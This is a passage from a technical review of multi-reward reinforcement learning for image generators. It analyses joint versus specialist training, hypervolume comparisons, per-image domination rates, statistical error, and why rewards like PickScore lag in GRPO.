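Chen and colleagues call their two kinds of joint training MORL-D and MORL-DR, where MORL means multi-objective reinforcement learning. Both draw each batch of prompts from one of three sets, made for GenEval, PickScore and OCR, and use the sets equally often by default. MORL-D uses a separate reward for each set, while MORL-DR averages PickScore into the reward for GenEval and OCR prompts.

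The next table gives each joint model's score, with the retained gain in brackets.

| Base model | Joint run | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MORL-D | 0.91 (92%) | 22.067 (18%) | 0.942 (102%) |
| | MORL-DR | 0.67 (−4%) | 21.834 (3%) | 0.641 (12%) |
| FLUX.1-dev | MORL-D | 0.88 (91%) | 22.026 (1%) | 0.932 (90%) |
| | MORL-DR | 0.88 (91%) | 22.112 (7%) | 0.952 (95%) |

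On Stable Diffusion, MORL-D nearly matched the specialists on GenEval and OCR but missed most of the available gain in PickScore, which Chen and colleagues attribute to domination by other rewards such as OCR. MORL-DR stayed close to the base model on all three. It did far better on FLUX.1-dev, where it achieved over 90 per cent of the available gain on two rewards and slightly outperformed MORL-D, so averaging the rewards doesn't always produce poor results. PickScore lagged behind the other two rewards in all four runs.

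Chen and colleagues report their headline results as percentage improvements over the base model, which makes changes in PickScore hard to judge. MORL-D on Stable Diffusion raised OCR by 57 per cent and PickScore by 1.3 per cent, but even the PickScore specialist raised PickScore by only 7.2 per cent, because the scores start near 22.

A retained gain also includes improvement that would have happened without training on that reward. On FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval specialist reached a PickScore of 22.057 without training on PickScore, while MORL-D, which did train on it, reached 22.026.

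The OCR figure can reach 102 per cent because a specialist's score isn't a ceiling. The OCR specialist trained for 1,600 steps. Chen and colleagues gave the joint runs a number of steps "comparable" to the overall total for their own method, about 20,200 across the three rewards. If a third of those went to each reward, the joint run would have made about 6,700 updates on OCR, four times as many as the specialist. It would also have made more PickScore updates than the PickScore specialist's 4,500, so too little training probably doesn't explain the low PickScore figure.

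On Stable Diffusion, two of the held-out metrics suggest that the specialist's PickScore advantage over MORL-D is not just reward hacking. The PickScore specialist raised MPS by 0.98 and VILA by 0.72, while MORL-D raised them by only 0.32 and 0.08. Exploiting flaws specific to PickScore would not have produced those differences, although reward models trained on similar judgements may share some weaknesses. The evidence is mixed on FLUX.1-dev, where the specialist's VILA score fell.

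A plain weighted sum did better on PickScore in *APEX* (2026), which reports a run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four equally weighted rewards: OCR, PickScore, an aesthetic score and DeQA. Every image received all four scores. The joint model kept 88 per cent of the OCR specialist's gain and 50 per cent of the PickScore specialist's. Retained gain can't be calculated for the other two rewards because they had no specialists. But much of the PickScore gain may have come from something other than the PickScore reward, because the OCR specialist had 40 per cent of that gain without training on PickScore.

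*APEX* also proposes its own method, and presents the method's PickScore of 23.03 as 98 per cent of the specialist's. The base model already scores 92 per cent of the specialist's PickScore. The method retains 72 per cent of the specialist's gain over the base model, which is still a clear improvement on the weighted sum.

### Comparing fronts

Some comparisons need no common scale because one model dominates the other. On Stable Diffusion, MORL-D dominates both MORL-DR and the OCR specialist. The GenEval and PickScore specialists also each dominate MORL-DR, so training on either of those rewards alone produced better scores on all three rewards than joint training with MORL-DR. On FLUX.1-dev, MORL-DR instead dominates MORL-D, although the two joint runs tie on GenEval.

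Most pairs of models can't be ranked this way, and many methods produce a series of models that balance the rewards differently. Researchers often compare such series by hypervolume, a measure that *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) traces to Zitzler and Thiele. To calculate it, they pick a reference point, a set of poor scores that every model should beat. With two rewards, each model covers the rectangle between the reference point and its scores. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlap once. With three rewards it is a volume, and the measure extends to any number of rewards.

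Two specialists might score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), while a balanced model scores (0.5, 0.5). Measured from (0, 0), each specialist's rectangle has an area of 0.18. The two rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.04, so together they cover 0.32. The balanced model alone covers 0.25. All three together cover 0.41, so the balanced model adds 0.09.

Hypervolume is attractive because a set of models that dominates another always has the higher hypervolume. When neither set dominates, however, the ranking can depend on the reference point. With the original reference point, the specialists cover an area of 0.32 and the balanced model covers 0.25. If the reference point moves to (0.2, 0.2) and the scores stay the same, each specialist's rectangle shrinks to a line with no area, while the balanced model still covers 0.09 and so ranks higher.

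The choice of reference point matters even when it is less extreme. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set beats another by 44 to 40, but loses by 48 to 49 when the reference point changes. A common rule, described in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), places the point slightly below the worst score on the front for each objective, for instance by a tenth of the range. In the earlier example of a balanced model and two specialists, this rule gives (0.13, 0.13), and the balanced model wins by 0.14 to 0.10. Using a rule makes results comparable and stops researchers from picking a convenient point after seeing the results, but it still favours some shapes of front over others.

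#### A tenfold lead that depends on the reference point

The main comparison in *APEX* uses the base model as the reference point. Each method contributes a single model, so the hypervolume is just the product of its four improvements over the base model, after some scaling:

| Improvement over the base model | OCR | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
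| APEX | 0.24 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The product of the gains is 10.9 times as large for APEX as for the weighted sum. The aesthetic score accounts for a factor of more than four, because the weighted sum gained only 0.12 on it. A product favours balanced gains, but it is also sensitive to small errors in the smallest one. If the weighted sum's aesthetic gain had been 0.07 instead of 0.12, the ratio would have been almost 19.

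The paper's second comparison uses scores from early in training as the reference point and includes ten checkpoints per method, which gives a lead of 3.2 times. Applying the same reference point to the final scores in the main table gives a lead of 2.3 times, so the choice of reference point alone accounts for most of the drop.

The base model is a natural reference point, since a model that scores below it on any reward has been made worse on that reward by training. But with this reference point, even a tiny loss on one reward reduces a model's hypervolume to zero. The OCR specialist in the same table has a hypervolume of zero because it lost 0.07 on the aesthetic score and 0.01 on DeQA. The PickScore specialist, which gained on all four rewards, has a hypervolume 2.7 times that of the equal-weight joint model. Few people would conclude from this that training on a single reward is the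 better way to improve all four.

#### Scaling, weight settings and training budget

Scaling a reward does not affect such ratios. Dividing PickScore by 26, as *APEX* does, shrinks every hypervolume by the same factor, provided that the reference point is scaled too. But scaling can change which model has the higher average gain. On Chen and colleagues' raw scores, the PickScore specialist improved on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by an average of 0.59 across the three rewards, and MORL-D by 0.28. With PickScore divided by 26, the specialist's average falls to 0.09 and MORL-D's to 0.19. Averaging the retained gains also puts MORL-D ahead, by 71 to 56 per cent, but hides the fact that it retained only 18 per cent of the gain on PickScore. It is safer to report each reward separately.

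The number of models on each front also matters, because adding a model can only increase the hypervolume or leave it unchanged, and with noisy scores every extra model is another chance of a lucky result. Chen and colleagues drew a front for MORL-D from ten joint runs with different shares of the three prompt sets. For their own method, which mixes the weights of specialists, they evaluated thirteen mixtures after each round.

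The two series also cover different ranges. In the joint runs, each prompt set's share lay between one sixth and two thirds. The mixtures went from 0 to 100 per cent, so they included the single-reward models at the ends of the front. Chen and colleagues observe that MORL-D is confined to a small region. The narrower range of settings may partly explain this, though even a two-thirds share for PickScore brought only limited gains in PickScore.

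Each of the ten joint runs took as many training steps as the whole mixing method, so the MORL-D front required about ten times as much training. Once the specialists exist, another mixture needs no further training, only a new evaluation. Comparing the same number of models from each method would not show this practical advantage of mixing. Researchers should fix the amount of training if they want to know which method gives the better front for that amount, and compare single models if they want to know how good one balanced model can be.

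### Counting images that improve on every reward

All of these measures start from average scores. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) defines dominance between image models by the expected score on each reward. One model can therefore dominate another without improving any single image on every reward. Suppose half the images gain 3 points on beauty and lose 1 on fidelity, while the other half lose 1 on beauty and gain 3 on fidelity. Both averages rise by 1 point, although every image scores lower on one of the two rewards.

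Ba and colleagues proposed two measures in 2026 to expose such cases. For each of $N$ test images, let $\mathbf{R}_i$ be its scores on $K$ rewards and $\mathbf{R}_{i,b}$ the scores of the corresponding image from a baseline model. With $\succ$ for "dominates", the Joint Domination Rate and the Joint Collapse Rate are

$$\mathrm{JDR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl(\mathbf{R}_i \succ \mathbf{R}_{i,b}\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{JCR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl(\mathbf{R}_{i,b} \succ \mathbf{R}_i\bigr) .$$

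The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the first rate is the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward, and the second is the share that lose on every reward. The rest win on some rewards and lose on others.

In one run, Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four equally weighted rewards. They compared it with the original model on PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts.

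| Reward | Average before | Average after | Images that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.8965 | 0.8970 | 51.1% |
| HP | 0.7754 | 0.7763 | 52.1% |
| CLIP | 0.3372 | 0.3545 | 47.4% |
| HPS | 0.2856 | 0.2958 | 83.0% |

The joint model beats the original on all four average rewards, but only 12.7 per cent of its images won on all four. Another 3.2 per cent lost on all four, and 84 per cent were mixed. The average CLIP score rose by 5 per cent, although fewer than half the images improved on it. If both columns describe the same images, a minority must have gained a lot while most lost a little.

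The run on ICT alone shows more clearly that averages can hide losses. It raised the average ICT, CLIP and HPS scores and slightly lowered the average HP score. But 10.2 per cent of the images lost on all four rewards, more than the 7.7 per cent that won on all four.

The domination and collapse rates should be compared with what the win rates in the table would produce if the four rewards were independent. In that case, the domination rate would be 10.5 per cent ($0.511 \times 0.521 \times 0.474 \times 0.830$) and the collapse rate 2.1 per cent. The observed rates are only slightly higher. A domination rate of 12.7 per cent is therefore about what one should expect when three of the four win rates are close to a half, and it doesn't show that the rewards conflict. Even a copy of the baseline that differed only in its random noise would win on all four rewards 6 per cent of the time if they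 were independent.

For the same reason, the rate falls as the number of rewards grows. The equal-weight model has a domination rate of 26.6 per cent on ICT and HP alone, so a figure for two rewards cannot be compared with a figure for four. The rates also ignore the size of a change. An image that gains slightly on all four rewards counts as a success, while one that gains a lot on three and loses slightly on the fourth does not. The rates are best read alongside the averages, which reflect the size of changes but not whether each image improves on every reward.

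### Which differences are larger than chance?

Every score comes from a limited number of test images, so some differences between models will be accidents. GenEval marks each image as right or wrong. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ images right, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Chen and colleagues used 553 GenEval cases, so a score of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between two models scoring near 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.028, so a gap smaller than about twice that, or 0.055, could easily be due to chance. For scores near 0.9, this threshold drops to about 0.035.

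The OCR score allows partial credit, but because it lies between 0 and 1, the formula still gives an upper limit on the error. Chen and colleagues tested 1,018 cases. The published tables give average PickScores but not the spread between images, so the table below assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points per image, over 2,048 images.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Larger than chance? |
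|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | | | |
| GenEval: MORL-D and base | +0.23 | 0.023 | Yes |
| GenEval: MORL-D and specialist | −0.02 | 0.016 | No |
| GenEval: MORL-DR and base | −0.01 | 0.028 | No |
| OCR: MORL-D and specialist | +0.008 | at most 0.011 | No |
| PickScore: MORL-D and base | +0.28 | about 0.05 | Yes |
| PickScore: MORL-D and specialist | −1.29 | about 0.05 | Yes |
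| **FLUX.1-dev** | | | |
| GenEval: MORL-D and specialist | −0.02 | 0.019 | No |
| OCR: MORL-D and specialist | −0.039 | at most 0.010 | Yes |
| PickScore: MORL-D and base | +0.02 | about 0.05 | No |

The shortfall in PickScore is far too large to be due to chance, even if the images varied several times as much as assumed. On GenEval, however, the joint runs that scored 0.88 and 0.91 cannot be distinguished from their specialists. The 92 per cent retained gain on Stable Diffusion has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, so full retention is quite possible. MORL-D may not have beaten the OCR specialist either, since it dominates that specialist only if the 0.008 difference in OCR is real.

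These figures are rough because they treat the images from two models as unrelated. Both models are given the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the true errors are smaller. GenEval's overall score is also an average over six categories, which reduces the error slightly. Scores for a single category rest on far fewer images and are much less certain.

The joint rates also have sampling error. With about 1,600 images, a domination rate near 13 per cent has a standard error of 0.8 points. Ba and colleagues report a collapse rate of 2.39 per cent for their method and 2.57 per cent for the best alternative, a difference of about three images.

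None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed could produce different scores, and testing on more images would not reveal that. *APEX* reports single runs and calls this standard practice. Ba and colleagues report each baseline's best checkpoint, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Chen and colleagues note that joint training can be unstable and that PickScore often collapses during it, so the variation between runs may be considerable. The result that most needs repeating is MORL-DR on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where a full training run on three rewards hardly changed the model.

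## Why does joint training leave some rewards behind?

In three of Chen and colleagues' four joint runs, GenEval and OCR scores came close to those of their specialists, while PickScore gained little. One possible reason is that a single model cannot maximise all the rewards. Alternatively, the arithmetic that combines several scores into one advantage may favour some rewards or lose information. The parameter changes that raise one reward may also undo those that raise another, or the rewards may need different training conditions. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can correct bad arithmetic but cannot use a different algorithm to get past a true limit of the model.

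### Real trade-offs

Rewards that rise together at first can conflict once the model is close to the Pareto front. Chen and colleagues explain that optimising one reward also raises a related one until the model has run out of changes that improve both. Adding a missing object, for example, may improve both scores, but once all the objects are there, the model may have to lower one score to raise the other.

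*MEND* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on several rewards. One test turned off guidance, a common technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. The base model scores badly without guidance, so it had a lot of room to improve.

| Trained on | PickScore | HPS, version 2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 20.58 | 0.207 | −0.52 | 0.239 |
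| PickScore | 24.03 | 0.301 | 1.13 | 0.273 |
| HPS, version 2.1 | 23.06 | 0.360 | 1.21 | 0.268 |
| ImageReward | 22.33 | 0.303 | 1.51 | 0.266 |
| CLIP score | 22.27 | 0.268 | 0.98 | 0.314 |

Every run raised all four reward scores, and each run scored highest on the reward it was trained on. The runs also raised an aesthetic score and HPSv3, but a measure of diversity fell from 0.578 to between 0.18 and 0.29. The table is consistent with the idea that rewards rise together at first. It doesn't show that the remaining differences are unavoidable, because a model trained on only one reward should score higher on that reward anyway.

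Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-OPD*, pushed a single reward further. They trained the same base model on OCR with Flow-GRPO and with their own algorithm. Flow-GRPO raised OCR from 0.583 to 0.925, and GenEval and PickScore rose slightly too. The new algorithm took OCR to 0.975, but GenEval fell from 0.522 to 0.419 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.11. (Their GenEval scores come from a strict version of the test.)

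The team also trained one model on a mixture of rewards, and it scored 0.960 on OCR, 0.952 on GenEval and 23.39 on PickScore. Its OCR score was only 0.015 below the specialist's, and it avoided the specialist's losses on the other two metrics. Those losses therefore arose mostly because nothing in the specialist's training preserved the other qualities, not because legible text required them.

A similar comparison can show whether a joint run's shortfall was avoidable. If another model built from the same base dominates the joint model, the joint model isn't on the front. On FLUX.1-dev, Chen and colleagues' own method, which merges specialists, produced a model that dominates MORL-D:

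| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORL-D | 0.88 | 22.026 | 0.932 |
| Merged model | 0.89 | 22.951 | 0.957 |

The merged model kept 61 per cent of the specialist's PickScore gain, so a real trade-off can't explain why MORL-D kept almost none. The result is less clear on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the merged model scored 0.49 points higher than MORL-D on PickScore but 0.01 lower on GenEval and 0.019 lower on OCR. Those two losses are small enough to be due to chance.

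Proving that a trade-off is real is much harder than disproving one, because a dominating model may exist that nobody has trained. The *Self-OPD* results do not rule out a trade-off at higher scores. The mixed-reward model beat the Flow-GRPO specialists on GenEval and OCR and kept 84 per cent of the PickScore specialist's gain. Compared with specialists trained by the newer algorithm, it kept nearly all the gain on GenEval and 96 per cent on OCR, but only 48 per cent on PickScore.

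### Unequal spread in a weighted sum

Lee and colleagues point out that GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of images made from the same prompt, so only differences within the group affect training. When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, one that hardly varies within a group has little influence on training, however high its scores are.

Suppose the model makes four images from one prompt. Each image gets a score of 0 or 1 from an object detector and a beauty score between 0 and 1, and the developer adds the two with equal weights.

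| Image | Detector | Beauty | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −1.04 |
| D | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.96 |

The sums have a mean of 1.34 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Image A, the least beautiful, gets an advantage of 0.96, and image D, the most beautiful, gets −0.96. The update therefore makes A more likely and D less likely, even though the developer weighted beauty and correctness equally.

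The effect follows from how the spreads enter the formula. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and let $z_k$ be an image's score on that reward after subtracting the group mean and dividing by $\sigma_k$. The advantage from a weighted sum is then

$$\hat{A} = \frac{w_1\sigma_1 z_1 + w_2\sigma_2 z_2}{\sigma_R} ,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the sum. The effective weight of a reward is $w_k\sigma_k$, not $w_k$. Here the detector's spread is 0.5 and the beauty score's is 0.028, so the detector counts about 18 times as much. Image D would get a positive advantage only if the developer weighted beauty more than 12.5 times as heavily as the detector.

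Whether a reward with a small spread falls depends mostly on how it correlates with the reward that has the larger spread. If the images that passed the detector had also been the most beautiful, the same update would have favoured beauty too.

In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three equally weighted rewards: an OCR score, a check that the lettering had the requested colour, and PickScore divided by 26. OCR rose from 0.654 to 0.943 and the colour score from 0.814 to 0.947, but PickScore rose only from 22.24 to 22.59. They attribute this uneven result to the mismatch in reward scales. After the division by 26, improving an image by half a PickScore point adds 0.019 to its reward, while one wrong letter in a four-letter word lowers the OCR score by 0.25.

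Lyu and colleagues say rewards with larger magnitudes or variances dominate joint training. Only the variance matters here, because subtracting the group average removes any difference in the rewards' average levels. PickScore had the highest starting level of the three, at 0.855 after scaling.

#### Measured spreads in virtual try-on

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu et al., 2026) measured within-group spreads on a related task, in which a model redraws a photograph of a person with a different garment. A language model that can read images scores each result from 0 to 1 on five qualities, and the reward is the average score. "Garment transfer" covers the garment's placement and proportions, while "source integrity" is high if the person's face and hair and the background stay unchanged.

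At each of three stages of training, source integrity had the smallest within-group spread of the five qualities. Its standard deviation was 0.060 to 0.074, compared with 0.102 to 0.170 for garment transfer. At the peak of training, the source integrity score had risen by only 0.022, while the garment transfer score had risen by 0.110.

The small spread leads to a small gain because the method averages the five scores before dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers also blame the small spread, but they cite GRPO's division as the reason, and dividing a score by its own spread would enlarge small differences.

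Source integrity also started at 0.918, which left little room to improve. The other qualities allow a rough check on how much this mattered:

| Quality | Score before training | Gain at the peak | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment transfer | 0.771 | 0.110 | 48% |
| Source integrity | 0.918 | 0.022 | 27% |
| Lighting | 0.758 | 0.036 | 15% |

Source integrity did worse than garment transfer even after allowing for the ceiling. But lighting had a larger spread than source integrity and still achieved a smaller share of its possible gain, so spread can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be a real trade-off, because moving the arms can make a garment fit better while changing the person more. Pose or limb errors made up 38 per cent of the source-integrity errors, and one example was "arm pose restructured to fit reference long sleeve".

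If unequal spread is the cause, the neglected reward should recover when a developer raises its weight or normalises each reward separately before adding them. It may also recover without either change. Once all four images in the earlier example pass the detector, the detector's spread is zero and only beauty affects the advantages, which become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. This late recovery depends on dividing by the group's own spread. Flow-GRPO's code divides by the spread of the whole batch, so beauty would still have little effect while images from other prompts were failing the detector.

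### Different results with the same advantage

Adding rewards together can also hide which of them an image satisfied. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models. It considers two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so an output's total is 0, 1 or 2. If a group contains two outputs with totals of 0 and 1, dividing by the spread gives advantages of −1 and 1. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better output now satisfies both rewards instead of one.

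Equal totals cause a different problem. Suppose half the images in a group show the right objects with a misspelt sign, and the other half the wrong objects with a correct sign. Every total is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Normalising each reward separately would not help if the two rewards are weighted equally, because each is high exactly where the other is low and the normalised scores cancel out. This contradicts Liu, Dong and colleagues, who write that separate normalisation would give non-zero advantages in a case of this kind.

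Equal advantages are appropriate here if the developer values correct objects and correct spelling equally, since the two kinds of image are then equally good. The loss is more serious in the first case, where an image that gets everything right may be reinforced no more strongly than one that gets half of it right.

One fix is to leave out the division by the spread. This restores some of the lost information, because totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. The researchers tried this on a task in which a language model had to call software tools correctly and in a set format. Correctness improved as much as when they normalised each reward separately, but the model failed to learn the format.

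The *GDPO* experiments cover tool use, mathematics and programming, but not images. Exact ties should be rarer with image rewards, since PickScore varies continuously and OCR gives partial credit. Lost information also weakens the signal from every reward, so on its own it would slow the whole run instead of leaving PickScore behind the other rewards.

MORL-DR's failure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium looks like such a slowdown, but the same formula worked far better on FLUX.1-dev, so the slowdown can't be the whole explanation.

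### Gradient conflict

Joint training can also fail because different rewards require different changes to the same parameters. The gradient $g_k$ is the list of parameter changes that raises reward $k$ fastest. With two equally weighted rewards, a basic training step changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = \eta(g_1 + g_2)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. For a small step, the change in the expected first reward, $J_1$, is approximately

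$$\Delta J_1 \approx g_1 \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\left(|g_1|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right) .$$

The dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first term, $|g_1|^2$, is the progress that reward 1 would make alone, and the second is the effect of the other reward. Reward 1 falls if

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 < -|g_1|^2 .$$

Take a model with only two parameters, and let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Then $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -2$ and $|g_1|^2 = 1$, so the condition holds. The combined gradient is $(-1, 1)$. A step along it with learning rate $\eta$ lowers reward 1 by $\eta$ and raises reward 2 by $3\eta$.

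The condition depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle $\varphi$ between them. An equivalent form is

$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{|g_1|}{|g_2|} .$$

A small training step on a weighted sum of two rewards can lower the first only if the second contributes a longer gradient, because the cosine between the two gradients is never below −1. A reward that varies more between images usually contributes a longer gradient, so when the gradients conflict, the reward that varies less is more likely to fall.

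*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) uses a weaker test that counts any negative cosine as a conflict. Both rewards can still rise during such a conflict. If $g_2$ were $(-0.5, 1)$, reward 1 would gain $0.5\eta$ per step, half of what it would gain alone. That resembles most of Chen and colleagues' joint runs, where PickScore rose but stayed far below its specialist's score.

Gradients can conflict without a real trade-off between the rewards. In the first example, changing the parameters by a small multiple of $(1, 3)$ would raise both rewards equally. Some direction always improves both unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, as happens on the Pareto front. Before the model reaches the front, a better method can improve both rewards despite the conflict.

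The formulas describe a plain gradient step. Chen and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so the exact threshold would differ in their runs.

#### Falling scores are indirect evidence

Researchers often infer gradient conflict from the final scores. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a growing set of rewards:

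| Rewards used in training | GenEval | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and OCR | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GenEval, OCR and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, OCR, PickScore and DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

By the last row, GenEval had lost two thirds of its original gain. Fang and colleagues treat the decline as support for gradient conflict, and it is consistent with that explanation. But adding a reward also changes the relative weight of the others and may leave less training for each. These effects could have lowered GenEval even if the gradients had been at right angles.

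#### Are there direct measurements?

Measuring the angle between the gradients would be a better test, but no one seems to have published that measurement for two image rewards during joint training. The closest evidence comes from other combinations of goals.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video generator with a human-preference reward and an adversarial loss, which pushes the generator to fool a second network that judges its output. Over 1,000 training steps, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.14 with a reward model that worked on pixels, −0.06 with one that had a separate network, and 0.41 when both goals shared a network. At −0.14, one gradient would have to be more than seven times as long as the other before the combined step worsened the goal with the shorter gradient, and at −0.06 about 17 times as long.

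*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examined a model that both interprets and generates images, and found that the gradients for the two tasks were almost at right angles. The paper also tried the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. This barely changed the images' CLIP scores, as expected when there is almost nothing to remove.

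Both papers suggest that the gradients for two goals can oppose each other only weakly, even when people expect the goals to clash. But random noise in the gradients can hide a conflict. If noise makes up half the squared length of each gradient, a true cosine of −0.8 appears as about −0.4. A convincing test would use large batches, measure the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them, and repeat the measurement throughout a joint training run.

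### What MORL-D rules out

MORL-D helps to separate these explanations. Each of its images receives only one reward, so there is no sum in which one reward could outweigh another or obscure which one the image satisfied. Yet MORL-D kept only 18 per cent of the specialist's PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1 per cent on FLUX.1-dev, so mixing rewards within an image can't be the cause.

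Unequal spread could still matter if the code divides by a spread calculated across several sets of prompts. Suppose rewards typically differ from the group average by 0.02 for scaled PickScore and 0.3 for OCR, and the shared spread is 0.2. The advantages would then be about 0.1 and 1.5, so PickScore would have far less influence. Chen and colleagues' formula divides by the group's own spread, and each of their batches contains prompts from only one set. Either choice would prevent the problem if the code calculates the spread within a single group or batch.

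#### Learning speed

Some rewards may also be easier to learn than others. In their language experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on the easiest reward even when the developer gives a harder one a larger weight. Chen and colleagues trained their Stable Diffusion specialists for 1,600 steps on OCR, 4,100 on GenEval and 4,500 on PickScore, which fits this explanation.

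FLUX.1-dev does not fit this explanation. Its PickScore specialist gained 1.56 points in only 1,250 steps, the same number as the OCR specialist took and fewer than half as many as the GenEval specialist. If the joint run divided its steps equally, it spent about 5,800 on PickScore, but PickScore rose by only 0.02. The model could learn PickScore quickly when trained on it alone, so something in the joint run must have prevented that learning or undone it.

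#### Different prompts and penalties

One possible cause is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since a setting that suits one reward can hold back another. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) left the penalty out of most experiments because it slowed training, but kept a small one for GenEval, where results were worse without it.

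Chen and colleagues used the same penalties in the joint runs as in the specialist runs:

| Base model | GenEval prompts | PickScore prompts | OCR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Joint training updates the same parameters on all three sets of prompts. If training on PickScore changes the general look of the model's images, that change will probably appear in images for GenEval and OCR prompts too. On those prompts, a stronger penalty pulls the model back towards its original look, and no reward favours the new one. The FLUX.1-dev specialist for PickScore was trained without a penalty, but the joint model had one on two thirds of its batches. This would help explain why MORL-D kept even less of the PickScore gain on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion.

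Two base models are too few to confirm that pattern, and conflict between the rewards could produce the same shortfall. The merged model's better PickScore is also inconclusive. After each round of merging, Chen and colleagues replaced the reference model with the newly merged one, so the penalty no longer held the model near its starting point. If the joint runs kept the original reference throughout, the penalty restricted their models more.

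Repeating MORL-D without the penalty, or with a reference that resets on the same schedule, would distinguish between the two explanations. A large rise in PickScore would suggest that the penalty had been holding it down. If PickScore stayed low, the most likely remaining cause would be conflict between its gradient and those of GenEval and OCR, which could be measured directly in the same runs.

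## Can one training run combine the rewards better?

When one reward lags behind in joint training, the simplest remedy is to give it a larger weight. ReNO, a 2024 method by Eyring and colleagues, relies on weights that developers set by hand. It leaves the image model unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of each picture to raise a sum of four scores:

$$R = w_1\,\text{ImageReward} + w_2\,\text{PickScore} + w_3\,\text{HPS} + w_4\,\text{CLIP} .$$

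*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) uses the same four-part reward to train a LoRA that corrects the noise in a single step. This raised the GenEval score of SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator, from 0.67 to 0.70, although GenEval was not one of the four rewards. A weighted sum can therefore be useful, at least when its rewards overlap as much as these do.

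The weights have to make up for differences in spread, because a reward that hardly varies between images from the same prompt has little influence on GRPO. Ba and colleagues measured the standard deviations of their four rewards over 50 images per prompt, partway through a training run:

| Reward | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
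| HPS | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| HP | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

For HP to count as much as ICT, its weight would have to be 150 times as large on the first prompt, 100 times on the second and 120 times on the third. A ratio of 120 would come close on all three, so well-chosen weights can correct most of a mismatch in scale. But fixed weights can't adjust when the scores' spreads change during training. On one prompt, the standard deviation fell by 46 per cent for the CLIP score and 31 per cent for ICT between steps 100 and 500, which shifts the balance between them.

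Finding good weights can also take many training runs, since trying five values for each of four weights would require 625. Ba and colleagues tried four settings, in which no reward had more than four times the weight of another. The share of images that beat the original model on all four rewards stayed between 12.4 and 13.4 per cent, a range little wider than the standard error of 0.8 points. At most 57 per cent of images beat the original on HP, compared with 90 per cent for the HP specialist, perhaps because a fourfold weight is too small to offset a hundredfold difference in spread. Spread can't explain everything, though, because HPS also varies little and 80 to 86 per cent of images still beat the original on it.

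### Normalising each reward separately

A more systematic remedy is to divide each reward by its own spread before adding them up:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)} .$$

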